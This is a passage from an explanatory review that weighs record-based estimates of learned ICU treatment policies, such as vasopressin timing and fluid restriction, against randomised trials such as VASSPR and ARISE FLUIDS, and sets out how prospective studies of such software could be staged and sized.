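A high action-matching score may also make unsafe recommendations harder to catch. Suppose a doctor sees 20 recommendations per shift and agrees with 99 per cent of them, and the policy's recommendation is unsafe in one disagreement out of ten. The doctor would see an unsafe recommendation about once in 50 shifts, and after months of agreement might approve it without checking the dose. Agreement can also create false confidence. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* warns that when a clinician and a language model reason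 from the same data, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Agreement with a cloned policy is not independent confirmation either, because the policy repeats what other doctors did with similar data.

If doctors do check less, a policy that matches their decisions more closely might not make care safer. If a policy is unsafe in 100 of 10,000 decisions and doctors stop 83 per cent of these errors, 17 get through. If a closer-matching policy is unsafe in only 30 of 10,000 but doctors now stop 40 per cent, 18 get through.

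This decline is still a conjecture for dosing in intensive care. The prescribing and mock-ICU experiments took each doctor about an hour or less. The radiologists all saw the correct run first, so it's unclear from their results how much that run contributed. Researchers could test the idea in simulated shifts by giving one group a long run of agreement and another frequent disagreements, then showing both the same unsafe dose.

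### Few reviewers with similar training

Like the hazard tests, a review of only 30 decisions can't rule out rare dangers. Narrowing the margin of error requires reviewing more cases, because adding reviewers only makes the ratings steadier.

Reviewers also share habits. The three consultants in the 2020 pilot worked for the same hospital group, and the same American board had certified all five members of the sepsis panel. They may reject an unfamiliar treatment that would help, or accept a familiar one that does harm. Adding colleagues with the same training wouldn't correct this, but reviewers from other countries might show which judgements are local custom.

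Written cases can also omit what the treating doctor saw. The six complex cases included findings from physical examinations and scans, taken from discharge notes, which reduced this problem. But a written case still leaves out how the patient responds over the next hour, which often determines the next dose.

No patient in any of these studies received a treatment because of the advice. The panel's ratings are predictions about who would benefit, and the researchers describe both the ratings and their own estimates from hospital records as imperfect proxies for survival. In complex cases, both measures were unfavorable to the policy. This agreement gives the finding some support, but specialists' opinions and hospital records both come from current practice, so they could be wrong in the same way.

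## What randomised trials found when they tested advice drawn from records

A randomised trial can reveal errors that hospital records and specialists share, because assigning treatment by chance makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Large trials have tested, in a simplified form, the advice of two learned policies for septic shock. One policy started the drug vasopressin more often than doctors did, and when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. The other gave less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. Estimates from the records suggested fewer deaths under both policies, but the trials found no such benefit.

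### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first. If blood pressure stays too low, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a natural hormone that also narrows blood vessels, but they don't specify the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used offline reinforcement learning to look for that time.

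Researchers derived a rule from data on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on data from 10,217 patients in MIMIC-IV, the eICU database and a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's shock into one-hour steps, and at each step the rule recommended whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score of organ failure.

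| In the 10,217 validation patients | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differed most from clinicians in how many patients would get the drug. It recommended the drug for 8,884 patients, and clinicians started it in 2,362 of them. The one-hour difference in timing means less, because the two medians describe different groups of patients. In the MIMIC-IV data, the rule's median start was actually an hour later than the clinicians'.

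### What the records implied

Weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded stays to resemble care under the rule, estimated the rule's value at 31 points above the clinicians' (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). These points come from the study's own reward scale, which combines several outcomes, so they can't be converted into deaths. In 628 Californian patients whose records were not used in training, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

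The article gives no effective sample size, but few stays seem to have followed the rule closely. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the clinicians started vasopressin, they started it in the same hour in only 338. In about 509 others, neither started it. Treatment with vasopressin therefore matched the rule exactly in only about 847 patients, or 8 per cent. If the weighting gave no weight to stays that departed from the rule, the estimate rests on these patients alone.

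The result that attracted most attention came from a different analysis, in which Kalimouttou and colleagues noted whether the clinicians' action matched the rule in each hour and weighted the data to adjust for recorded severity. The odds of death were 19 per cent lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). In all, 40.6 per cent of the validation patients died in hospital. Lowering the odds by 19 per cent would reduce that to 35.6 per cent, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients (range roughly two to seven). Even if the odds ratio is accurate, this overstates what a hospital could gain, because usual care already matches the rule some of the time.

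A fall in mortality from 40.6 to 35.6 per cent is large for a change in the timing of one drug. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, calls the benefit "above expectations" and compares it with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The fall corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.88, close to the lower end of that interval. Those trials didn't test the rule's timing, however, so they don't directly contradict the result.

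#### How easily the result changed

The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which makes later rewards count for less, moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). None of these changes alters how the drug works, so a hospital would want the result to hold under all of them, although coarser data might make a real benefit harder to detect.

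A fairly weak hidden factor could also explain the result. The E-value was 1.46, and the same formula gives 1.27 for the end of the interval nearest to no effect. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly affect both treatment and survival by that much.

The study included two negative controls. The first tested whether agreement with the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It wasn't, but this test could reveal little about confounding, because severity of illness should not affect whether a death falls in an odd or even hour. The second replaced the learned rule with a crude one that started vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Its odds ratio for death was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Kalimouttou and colleagues treated this as a check that their method doesn't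 find benefits everywhere, but the result also gives no sign, in the same records, that a uniform early start saves lives.

Three other simple rules did significantly worse than the clinicians' actions. One started vasopressin when lactate rose above 4 mmol/L, another when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the third after allowing at least 12 hours for blood pressure to recover. All three delay the drug until shock is severe or persistent, so their worse results don't show that starting early helps.

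Reports of the study often simplified it. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the results suggested that clinicians could save lives by starting vasopressin earlier and more often. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted there, said more cautiously that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick, summarising the study for other doctors, found it interesting but not yet a reason to change practice.

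### Why the dose at the start is misleading

Other record studies also seemed to favour an early start. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes one in which patients who were on 28 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when vasopressin started had nearly twice the odds of death of those on 9, and patients on 72 had nearly four times the odds. But a patient on 72 micrograms is in much deeper shock, and some of those who started vasopressin at 9 would never have needed 28 whatever their doctors did. The time since shock began made no significant difference after the researchers adjusted for severity.

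A hospital protocol can look good for the same reason. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Mortality was 30.6 per cent in the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6 per cent in the other 57.

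The published percentages make it possible to work out who these patients were:

| | Followed the protocol | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressin | 35 (started at 0.25 or above) | 19 (started below 0.25) |
| Did not receive vasopressin | 63 (never reached 0.25) | 38 (reached 0.25) |

Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the first group never needed much norepinephrine, while two-thirds of those in the second did. Whether the protocol was followed therefore partly reflected how ill the patient was. After adjustment for several measures of severity, patients treated outside the protocol still had 2.27 times the odds of death (1.08 to 4.85). De Nadal warns that confounding may remain and that the result doesn't show cause and effect.

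### The VASSPR trial

The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) trial, run by the American hospital group Intermountain Health, tested when to add vasopressin. It compared two thresholds, which its entry in PRECIS-2, a database of trials that resemble ordinary care, gives as 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent. Once a patient reached the threshold, the recommendation was a fixed dose of 1.8 units of vasopressin an hour.

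The researchers randomised hospitals, not individual patients. Each of the 13 hospitals started with one of the two strategies, chosen at random, and switched to the other every month. Each hospital is therefore compared with itself, so a hospital with sicker patients can't distort the result much. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* states that the trial enrolled every adult with septic shock at these hospitals. Doctors knew which strategy was in force and could depart from it for any patient. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

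The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, almost twice the 2,050 in the PRECIS-2 entry. The two strategies did not differ significantly in survival or measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock gets worse.

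### Does the trial rule out the benefit in OVISS?

A trial can show "no significant difference" despite a real benefit if it is too small or if the two groups received similar treatment. Judging whether VASSPR rules out a benefit of five fewer deaths per 100 requires its confidence interval and the difference in treatment between the groups. Europa Press reports neither, nor the mortality in each group, but the trial's size allows a rough calculation.

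With 3,959 patients split evenly and mortality between 30 and 40 per cent, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus three percentage points. It would be somewhat wider because patients in the same hospital and month resemble each other. If mortality was the same under both strategies, the trial would rule out a five-point benefit from the early strategy, but not a two-point one. If mortality was two points lower with the early strategy, the difference would not be statistically significant, and a five-point benefit would remain possible.

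The margin applies to the strategy as a whole, including patients whose treatment it didn't change. Patients who never need 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine get no vasopressin under either strategy, and those whose dose passes 0.4 within the first hour get it early under both. Doctors who ignored the recommendation would have made the groups even more alike. If the choice of strategy changed treatment in only half of the patients, and earlier vasopressin saved five lives per 100 among them, overall mortality would fall by 2.5 percentage points, which the trial could easily miss.

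#### A threshold is not the learned rule

VASSPR tested a change in the same direction as the OVISS rule, but not the rule itself. The rule depends on organ failure, lactate and the time since shock began, as well as the dose of norepinephrine. The median norepinephrine dose at which it would start vasopressin was 0.20, but a quarter of patients would have started below 0.08 and another quarter above 0.45. By the rule's standards, a fixed threshold of 0.1 would start vasopressin too late for the first group and far too early for the second.

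Many patients would also start vasopressin sooner under the lower threshold than under the rule. In all three external validation datasets in OVISS, the median dose of norepinephrine at the onset of shock was above 0.1, so more than half of those patients would have qualified for vasopressin at once. The trial's early strategy is therefore closer to the crude rule of starting vasopressin in everyone after two hours, and OVISS found no benefit from that rule either.

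The trial is good evidence against starting vasopressin early in most patients, but weaker evidence against timing the drug for each individual. If starting early in everyone saves few or no lives, individual timing could save many only if an early start helps some patients and harms others. Suppose an early start lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in half of patients and raises it by ten in the other half. Starting early in everyone then changes nothing on average. Compared with always waiting, timing the drug correctly for every patient would save five lives per 100 patients, and timing it correctly for three in four would save 2.5.

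Effects that large in opposite directions are possible, but nobody has shown that they exist. The higher rate of cardiogenic shock in VASSPR's early group suggests that starting early might harm some patients, though the difference was small and had no significant effect on outcomes that matter to patients.

Researchers could help settle this with the trial's own data by running the OVISS rule on each VASSPR patient at the point where norepinephrine reached 0.1, then separating the patients for whom it advised starting at once from those for whom it advised waiting. If the rule is right, the early strategy should do better than the late one in the first group and worse in the second. Because the strategy in force was random, hidden differences between patients would not explain such a pattern. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the contrast between them would be about six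 points. That is small enough to detect the 20-point contrast in the example above if the strategies had changed treatment in most patients, but detecting a contrast of four or five points would need a much larger trial.

### Less fluid and more vasopressor

Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than doctors gave. Two trials have since compared a strategy of restricted fluid and earlier vasopressors with one of more fluid and later vasopressors.

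CLOVERS, an American trial with 1,563 patients, found no reduction in deaths with less fluid, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful benefit or harm. ARISE FLUIDS, a trial led from Australia and New Zealand and published in June 2026, randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock. Its main outcome was the number of days patients were alive and out of hospital by day 90. The trial's abstract, reproduced in St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze*, gives a median of 76 days in both groups, with a margin of 2.7 days either way. Clinicians commenting on it for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that mortality at 90 days did not differ either.

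Restricting fluid had one clear advantage in ARISE FLUIDS. Fluid in the lungs occurred as an adverse event in 0.6 per cent of patients in the early vasopressor group and 5.0 per cent in the other group. This supports the part of the AI Clinician's average advice that favoured less fluid, at least for this complication.

These trials are a less direct test of the AI Clinician than VASSPR is of OVISS. The AI Clinician recommended doses every four hours, mostly for patients already in intensive care, while ARISE FLUIDS assigned an overall strategy in the emergency department. The trial's strategies also overlapped, as the share of patients who received any vasopressor was only 18.9 percentage points higher in the early group. If the benefit came only from giving vasopressors to patients who would otherwise have had none, a five-point fall in their mortality would lower mortality across the trial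 by less than one point. Earlier treatment and lower fluid volumes could have added to that, so the trial was a better test of the combined strategy than of vasopressors alone.

The average direction of a policy's advice is also a poor summary of the policy. Two policies can both give 20 per cent less fluid overall, one by withholding it from patients with heart failure and the other by withholding it from patients who are bleeding. A trial of restricted fluids can't distinguish between them. But it does remove one argument for the AI Clinician, that doctors generally give too much fluid and too little vasopressor, so any shift the other way would save lives.

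*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, reaches a similar conclusion about starting vasopressors before patients have had all their fluid. Two adequately powered trials in the review found that this did not improve survival in unselected patients. Observational studies had conflicting results, which the review attributes mainly to differences in severity and in how researchers defined "early". According to the review, early vasopressors are most likely to benefit patients who will probably need a lot of vasopressor and have very low diastolic blood pressure. It therefore recommends that doctors base the decision on each patient's physiology instead of a uniform protocol, and that future trials select patients in the same way. The two trials didn't test that recommendation, because they didn't select patients by these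 signs.

### Where records and trials agreed

Findings from records have sometimes agreed with trial results on the direction of an effect. In OVISS, patients had lower odds of starting kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, when their care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.47). In VANISH, a randomised trial described in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, patients started vasopressin fairly early, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and needed less kidney replacement.

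The size of the effect in OVISS is less trustworthy because its confidence interval, 0.46 to 0.49, is far too narrow for the number of patients. About 1,470 of the external validation patients began kidney replacement after shock onset. Even if they were split evenly between matching and non-matching care, the interval should run from about 0.42 to 0.52.

*Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* pooled results from observational studies and randomised trials. The observational studies linked earlier vasopressin to fewer deaths and shorter stays in intensive care. The randomised trials found less need for kidney replacement therapy but no definite survival benefit.

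Analyses of the same records can disagree about whether starting vasopressin early helps. *Vasopressin Initiation as a Second-Line VasoPressor in Early Septic Shock (VISPSS)* matched 73 patients who started vasopressin below 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute with 73 who started at higher doses. Both groups needed vasopressors for a median of about 87 to 89 hours, which fits the lack of benefit in VASSPR. But when "early" was defined as within four hours, a regression linked an early start to faster recovery from shock. If the paper had reported only one of these analyses, readers could not have known that the result depended on the definition.

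| Question | Records | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Does starting vasopressin early in most patients reduce deaths? | Yes in pooled observational studies, no in OVISS for a uniform start at two hours | No significant difference in VASSPR |
| Does it reduce kidney replacement? | Yes in OVISS, for care that matched the rule | Yes in VANISH and in pooled trials |
| Do less fluid and more vasopressor reduce deaths? | Yes, by the AI Clinician's estimate | No difference found in CLOVERS or ARISE FLUIDS |

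Three questions about one illness can't show how often records predict the results of trials. To estimate that, researchers would have to emulate many trials from records, fix each analysis before the trial's results are known, and count how often the two results fall within each other's margin of error. They would also need to include treatments that doctors adjust every few hours, because a high rate of agreement for drugs that patients either start or don't start would only weakly support a policy that makes 18 decisions per stay.

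## Designing the prospective study

VASSPR and the fluid trials tested simple strategies that resembled a learned policy's advice. To find out whether the policy itself helps, a hospital has to run the software on new patients. Doing this in stages is safest, because faults can then be found while they can harm few patients or none. The table gives an example for a policy that recommends norepinephrine doses in septic shock. Its limits are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own before enrolling anyone.

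| | Silent running | Supervised use | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Every adult with septic shock | Up to 50 adults on norepinephrine, excluding those with brain injury or comfort care | Thousands of adults for whom doctors would accept either form of care |
| Main outcomes | Late or missing advice, hazardous doses, share of patients whose care would change | Harm traced to a dose, time with low blood pressure, refusals | Death within 90 days |
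| When to stop | Any advice to stop a vasopressor in deep shock, or more than 1% of advice late | A second serious harm traced to the advice | A difference in deaths beyond a preset limit |
| What it can show | Whether the software works on live data | Whether staff can use it, and whether it often causes harm | Whether patients do better |

### Silent running

In *silent running*, the software reads live patient data and stores its recommendations where the treating staff can't see them. Live data are messier than the research database the policy learned from. The laboratory may report a lactate an hour late, a nurse may chart the 10:00 fluids at 11:30, and someone may correct a mistyped weight the next day.

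Researchers can run the policy twice on the same patients, once live and once on the completed record, to measure how often its recommended dose changes. Suppose the two runs give different doses in 600 of 10,000 decisions. For those 600, a retrospective score would be based on advice that no doctor could have received at the time.

Silent running also makes disagreements easier to explain, because a researcher can ask the doctor the same day why the dose differed from the policy's. The doctor may say that the patient had cold, mottled skin or that the family had just asked to stop treatment. Researchers can count the patients with at least one important disagreement to find how many patients' care the policy could change, which largely determines the size of the later trial.

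Running a policy silently, with its recommendations hidden from clinicians, has the same limit as scoring it on past records: neither can show how the policy would perform after its own mistakes, because its recommendations are never carried out. The study plan should also specify when researchers must alert clinicians during the study, such as when the software shows a pump running at ten times the intended rate.

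### Supervised use in a few patients

In the next stage, doctors see the advice and decide whether to follow it. They should enter their intended dose before seeing it, so that researchers can measure how much the advice changed the dose. The software should not display doses outside fixed limits.

*Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a 2026 review, describes what supervised advice might look like for another drug. Each recommendation would be linked to a time-stamped action, such as starting the drug, waiting or reassessing the patient, and stay within guideline limits on who is eligible. A recommendation to wait would expire after a set time, so that nobody treats advice from 08:00 as still valid at noon.

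Researchers can calculate in advance how likely a stopping rule is to end a study at a given rate of harm. Suppose a study of up to 50 patients will stop at the second serious harm that reviewers trace to the advice. If such harm occurs in 1 per cent of patients, the study has a 9 per cent chance of stopping. The chance is 72 per cent if the rate is 5 per cent, and 97 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

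Deaths are a poor basis for a stopping rule at this stage. If 30 per cent of patients with septic shock die under usual care, a group of 50 could easily have anywhere from 9 to 21 deaths. The study could therefore miss a large rise in mortality or stop because of chance alone.

Even a larger supervised study provides little evidence about rare harm. As with the hazard tests, if none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 30 patients a year in a hospital group that treats 3,000. The uncertainty is greater if the policy mostly agrees with doctors. If it changed the care of one patient in five, only 60 of the 300 received treatment they would not have had anyway. If none of those 60 was harmed, the true rate among such patients could still be about 5 per cent.

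### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of patients needed in each arm is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two arms. To detect a fall in mortality from 30 to 27 per cent, a trial needs about 3,550 patients per arm.

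That calculation assumes that the policy affects every patient. The table shows what happens if the policy lowers mortality by three points only in the patients whose care it changes, and if those patients have the same risk of death as the others.

| Share of patients whose care changes | Fall in mortality across the trial | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 points | 3,550 |
| Half | 1.5 points | 14,400 |
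| One in five | 0.6 points | 91,000 |
| One in twenty | 0.15 points | 1,460,000 |

When the share falls to a fifth, the trial needs about 25 times as many patients, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. VASSPR enrolled 3,959 adults in about 18 months. At that rate, enrolling 91,000 patients in each of two arms would take nearly 70 years.

A trial needs more patients to detect a reduction in deaths where few patients die. Mortality was 6.2 per cent in the test year for the diuretic policy that Lee and colleagues designed to fit into existing hospital routines. If the policy changed the care of 15 per cent of patients and cut those patients' risk of death by a tenth, a trial would need about a million patients per arm to detect the benefit.

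Doctors dilute the effect further when they reject the policy's recommendations. If the policy would change the care of one patient in five but doctors accept only half of those changes, it changes the care of one in ten.

Trials of this size also need rules for stopping early. An independent committee reviews the results at set points, using thresholds stricter than 5 per cent because repeated checks at that level would produce too many false alarms. It might stop the trial for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001, and for harm if it is below 0.01. Halfway through a trial of 7,100 patients, stopping for benefit would require a difference in mortality of about five percentage points, and stopping for harm about four.

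### What to test when the policy nearly always agrees

A hospital can't run a mortality trial with 91,000 patients per arm, so a policy that closely matches clinicians needs a different kind of test. One option is a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether the policy is no more than an agreed margin worse than usual care. With 30 per cent mortality in both arms and a margin of three percentage points, the trial needs about 3,660 patients per arm.

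However, a policy that nearly always agrees with clinicians can pass this test even if its choices are dangerous when it disagrees. Suppose the policy changes the care of one patient in 20 and raises the risk of death in those patients by ten percentage points. Mortality across the trial rises by only half a percentage point, and the policy has a 64 per cent chance of being declared non-inferior. The margin therefore has to apply to patients whose care the policy would change.

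If the policy is meant to copy doctors, its main benefit may be the time it saves. Along with safety, a trial could measure the minutes staff spend on each dose, the number of night calls and the delay between a test result and a new dose. Researchers should time the work directly, because a doctor may find software convenient even if it saves no time.

A study also needs fewer patients to detect a change in an intermediate outcome, such as time in a target range for glucose or blood pressure, than to detect a change in deaths. But a policy can improve intermediate outcomes without helping patients. For example, more vasopressor will usually raise blood pressure whether or not the patient is more likely to survive. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000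 patients. Eight trials reported an improvement in at least one measure of the care process, such as adherence to protocols, but only two reported fewer deaths.

### Allocating by patient, by hospital or by period

Randomising individual patients usually requires the fewest participants. Under the protocol for ARISE FLUIDS (*Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*), a central website assigned each patient to a treatment, so staff couldn't know the next assignment. Staff did know which treatment a patient was receiving, so the researchers chose a main outcome that did not depend on anyone's judgement.

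In a trial of software, doctors may also learn from the advice and use it for patients in the control arm. If control patients gained a third of a three-point benefit this way, the difference between the arms would shrink to two points, and the trial would need about 7,900 patients per arm instead of 3,550.

Randomising whole hospitals avoids most of this mixing, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. Alternating between strategies within each hospital, as VASSPR did, removes much of that disadvantage. If each hospital treats *m* patients in each of two periods, the number needed under individual randomisation has to be multiplied by

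1 + (m − 1)ρ + mη for fixed hospitals

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη for alternating periods

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same hospital and period, and η is the same correlation for two patients in the same hospital but different periods. With 150 patients per period, ρ = 0.01 and η = 0.008, the multipliers are 3.69 and 1.29.

| Allocation | Patients per arm | Hospitals with 300 patients each | Main weakness |
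|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 3,550 | 24 | Doctors may use the advice for control patients |
| By hospital | 13,100 | 88 | Hospitals differ in patients and practice |
| By alternating periods | 4,580 | 31 | Staff may keep to one strategy after the switch |

Alternating periods suit a fixed dose threshold better than a policy that teaches doctors something new, because doctors will still know it when the month ends. Staff also know which strategy is in use, so this could influence whom they enrol. VASSPR reduced this risk by including everyone who met its entry criteria. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial (VASSPR)*, lists no exclusions.

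Researchers can also randomise doctors. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 trial, gave one group of emergency physicians AI feedback on their sepsis care. This design is harder to use in an ICU, where patients change doctors at every shift.

### Randomising inside the electronic record

Hospital record software can assign patients at random and show the doctor a prompt at the moment of decision. The Cleveland Clinic's pilot of vasopressin timing, NCT06709573, uses this method. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2024), it planned to enrol 300 adults with septic shock who were receiving more than 5 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. The prompt to start vasopressin appears when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms a minute in the early arm, and between 20 and 35 in the standard arm.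 For an 80 kg patient, these doses are about 0.13–0.25 and 0.25–0.44 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

The pilot tests whether prompts can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. Its main outcome is the norepinephrine dose when vasopressin is started. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes the pilot as a study of feasibility and workflow. It began in April 2025 and was due to finish in May 2026. The registry still listed it as recruiting in March 2026, and no results appear to have been published by early December.

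The main outcome can be measured only in patients who start vasopressin. A patient whose norepinephrine dose peaks at 15 micrograms a minute would trigger the prompt in the early arm but not in the standard arm. Comparing deaths only among patients who received vasopressin would therefore favour the early arm, because its group would include less sick patients, as in the record studies described earlier. A fair comparison of deaths has to include every patient the software randomised.

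The registry also lists the care providers as blinded. They may not know the assignment beforehand, but a doctor who knows the design can work out a patient's arm from the dose at which the prompt appears.

#### Randomising only when policy and doctor disagree

The same technology offers a way around the 91,000-patient problem. The policy runs silently for every patient, and doctors enter their intended doses. The first time the policy's dose differs from the doctor's by more than a preset amount, the record system randomly assigns the patient either to have the advice shown from then on or to continue with usual care. The policy doesn't affect a patient's treatment before this assignment, so patients without a disagreement can't contribute to the difference between the arms.

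If one patient in five has such a disagreement and the advice lowers their mortality from 30 to 27 per cent, the trial again needs 3,550 patients per arm. The hospitals would have to monitor about 35,500 patients to find these 7,100, whereas a trial that randomised everyone would need 182,000. If patients with disagreements are sicker and the advice lowers their mortality from 45 to 42 per cent, the trial needs about 4,280 per arm.

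Doctors have to help decide how large a disagreement must be to trigger randomisation. Including trivial differences would dilute the effect, just as agreement does. The software should block doses that most doctors would refuse before randomisation, because including them would expose patients to known hazards. Doctors may also start entering whatever dose avoids a prompt, which researchers can detect by comparing intended doses with those recorded during silent running.

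### From a 16-patient insulin study to a randomised trial

Learned policies for insulin dosing have gone through more of these stages than those for fluids or vasopressors. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes testing one policy first on records and then in patients. The researchers compared its doses with clinicians' doses, then held blinded reviews. In one review, three experts preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's about 64 per cent of the time, and about 66 per cent when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

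The team then connected the policy to live hospital data, and endocrinologists judged 40 of its plans at the bedside. They accepted about 70 per cent at first and were willing to use 77.5 per cent after working with the system for at least two weeks. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but greater trust doesn't show that the advice is correct, and it can turn into over-reliance.

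Finally, 16 patients with type 2 diabetes received the policy's doses for up to five days in 2022. Doctors reviewed each plan and could reject it; they adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. The trial excluded people with acute complications of diabetes or planned surgery. It defined severe low blood glucose as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed help.

Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the study had no control group. Wang and colleagues had assumed in their sample size calculation that glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 when clinicians adjusted the insulin. The policy therefore achieved the fall they expected from ordinary care. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 per cent.

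#### The randomised trial

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an insulin system called iNCDSS, run by a team that included several of the researchers behind the 2023 policy. The team assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes on endocrinology wards in three Chinese hospitals to doses set by either the system or senior physicians. The paper cites a different early study as the source of the system, so the trial's result may not apply to the 2023 policy.

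The main outcome was the share of time over five days in which glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. Patients wore a continuous sensor, and the doctors did not use its readings to choose doses.

| | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 74 |
| Time in the target range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time slightly below it (3.0–3.9 mmol/L) | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Severe low glucose (below 2.2 mmol/L) | 0 | 0 |

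The difference in time in range was 2.7 percentage points in the system's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The trial had set a non-inferiority margin of six points, or 86 minutes a day. At the unfavourable end of the interval, patients on the system would spend 39 minutes a day less in range, which is well within the margin. The system was therefore non-inferior to the physicians, but the trial didn't show that it was better.

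This is good evidence that the system controls glucose about as well as experts do in similar patients over a few days. The comparison group makes the evidence much stronger than that from the 16-patient study. But the trial excluded patients who had infections, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or surgery during their stay, and such patients are common in intensive care. No severely low glucose occurred among 75 patients, though the true rate could still be about 4 per cent.

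Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9 per cent), so patients received almost exactly the doses it recommended. This makes the trial a fairly direct test of the system. Because physicians rejected only eight recommendations, however, the trial provides little evidence of how well they would catch errors.

The October 2026 review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* groups this result with trials of very different products, some of which control an insulin pump automatically. It warns that "AI-assisted" covers a range of methods, so success with one doesn't show that another is safe.

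### No randomised trial yet in intensive care

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have assigned ICU patients to a treatment policy learned from records. In the review by Munoz and colleagues, the two trials with fewer deaths tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system. Both tools identify patients who may need attention, whereas a treatment policy recommends what to give them.

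New policies are still at the retrospective stage. One of them, VentPilot, uses offline reinforcement learning to recommend ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes a study of 4,296 adults. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had more days off the ventilator. The difference was 5.0 days in the 283 internal validation patients and 3.1 days in 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic. But nobody had assigned these patients to its advice, so the comparison can mislead in the same way as the mortality plots described earlier.

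Researchers have registered a randomised trial of advice from a language model in medical ICUs. Syfrah lists two community hospitals as the first sites, and MedPath gives a target of about 1,000 patients. The main outcome is a composite of medical errors during the first seven days in the ICU. The trial may show whether doctors can use such advice safely, but it does not test a policy learned from treatment records. If the assessors count unusual treatment as an error, the outcome will partly measure agreement with normal practice.

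### Reporting standards and regulation

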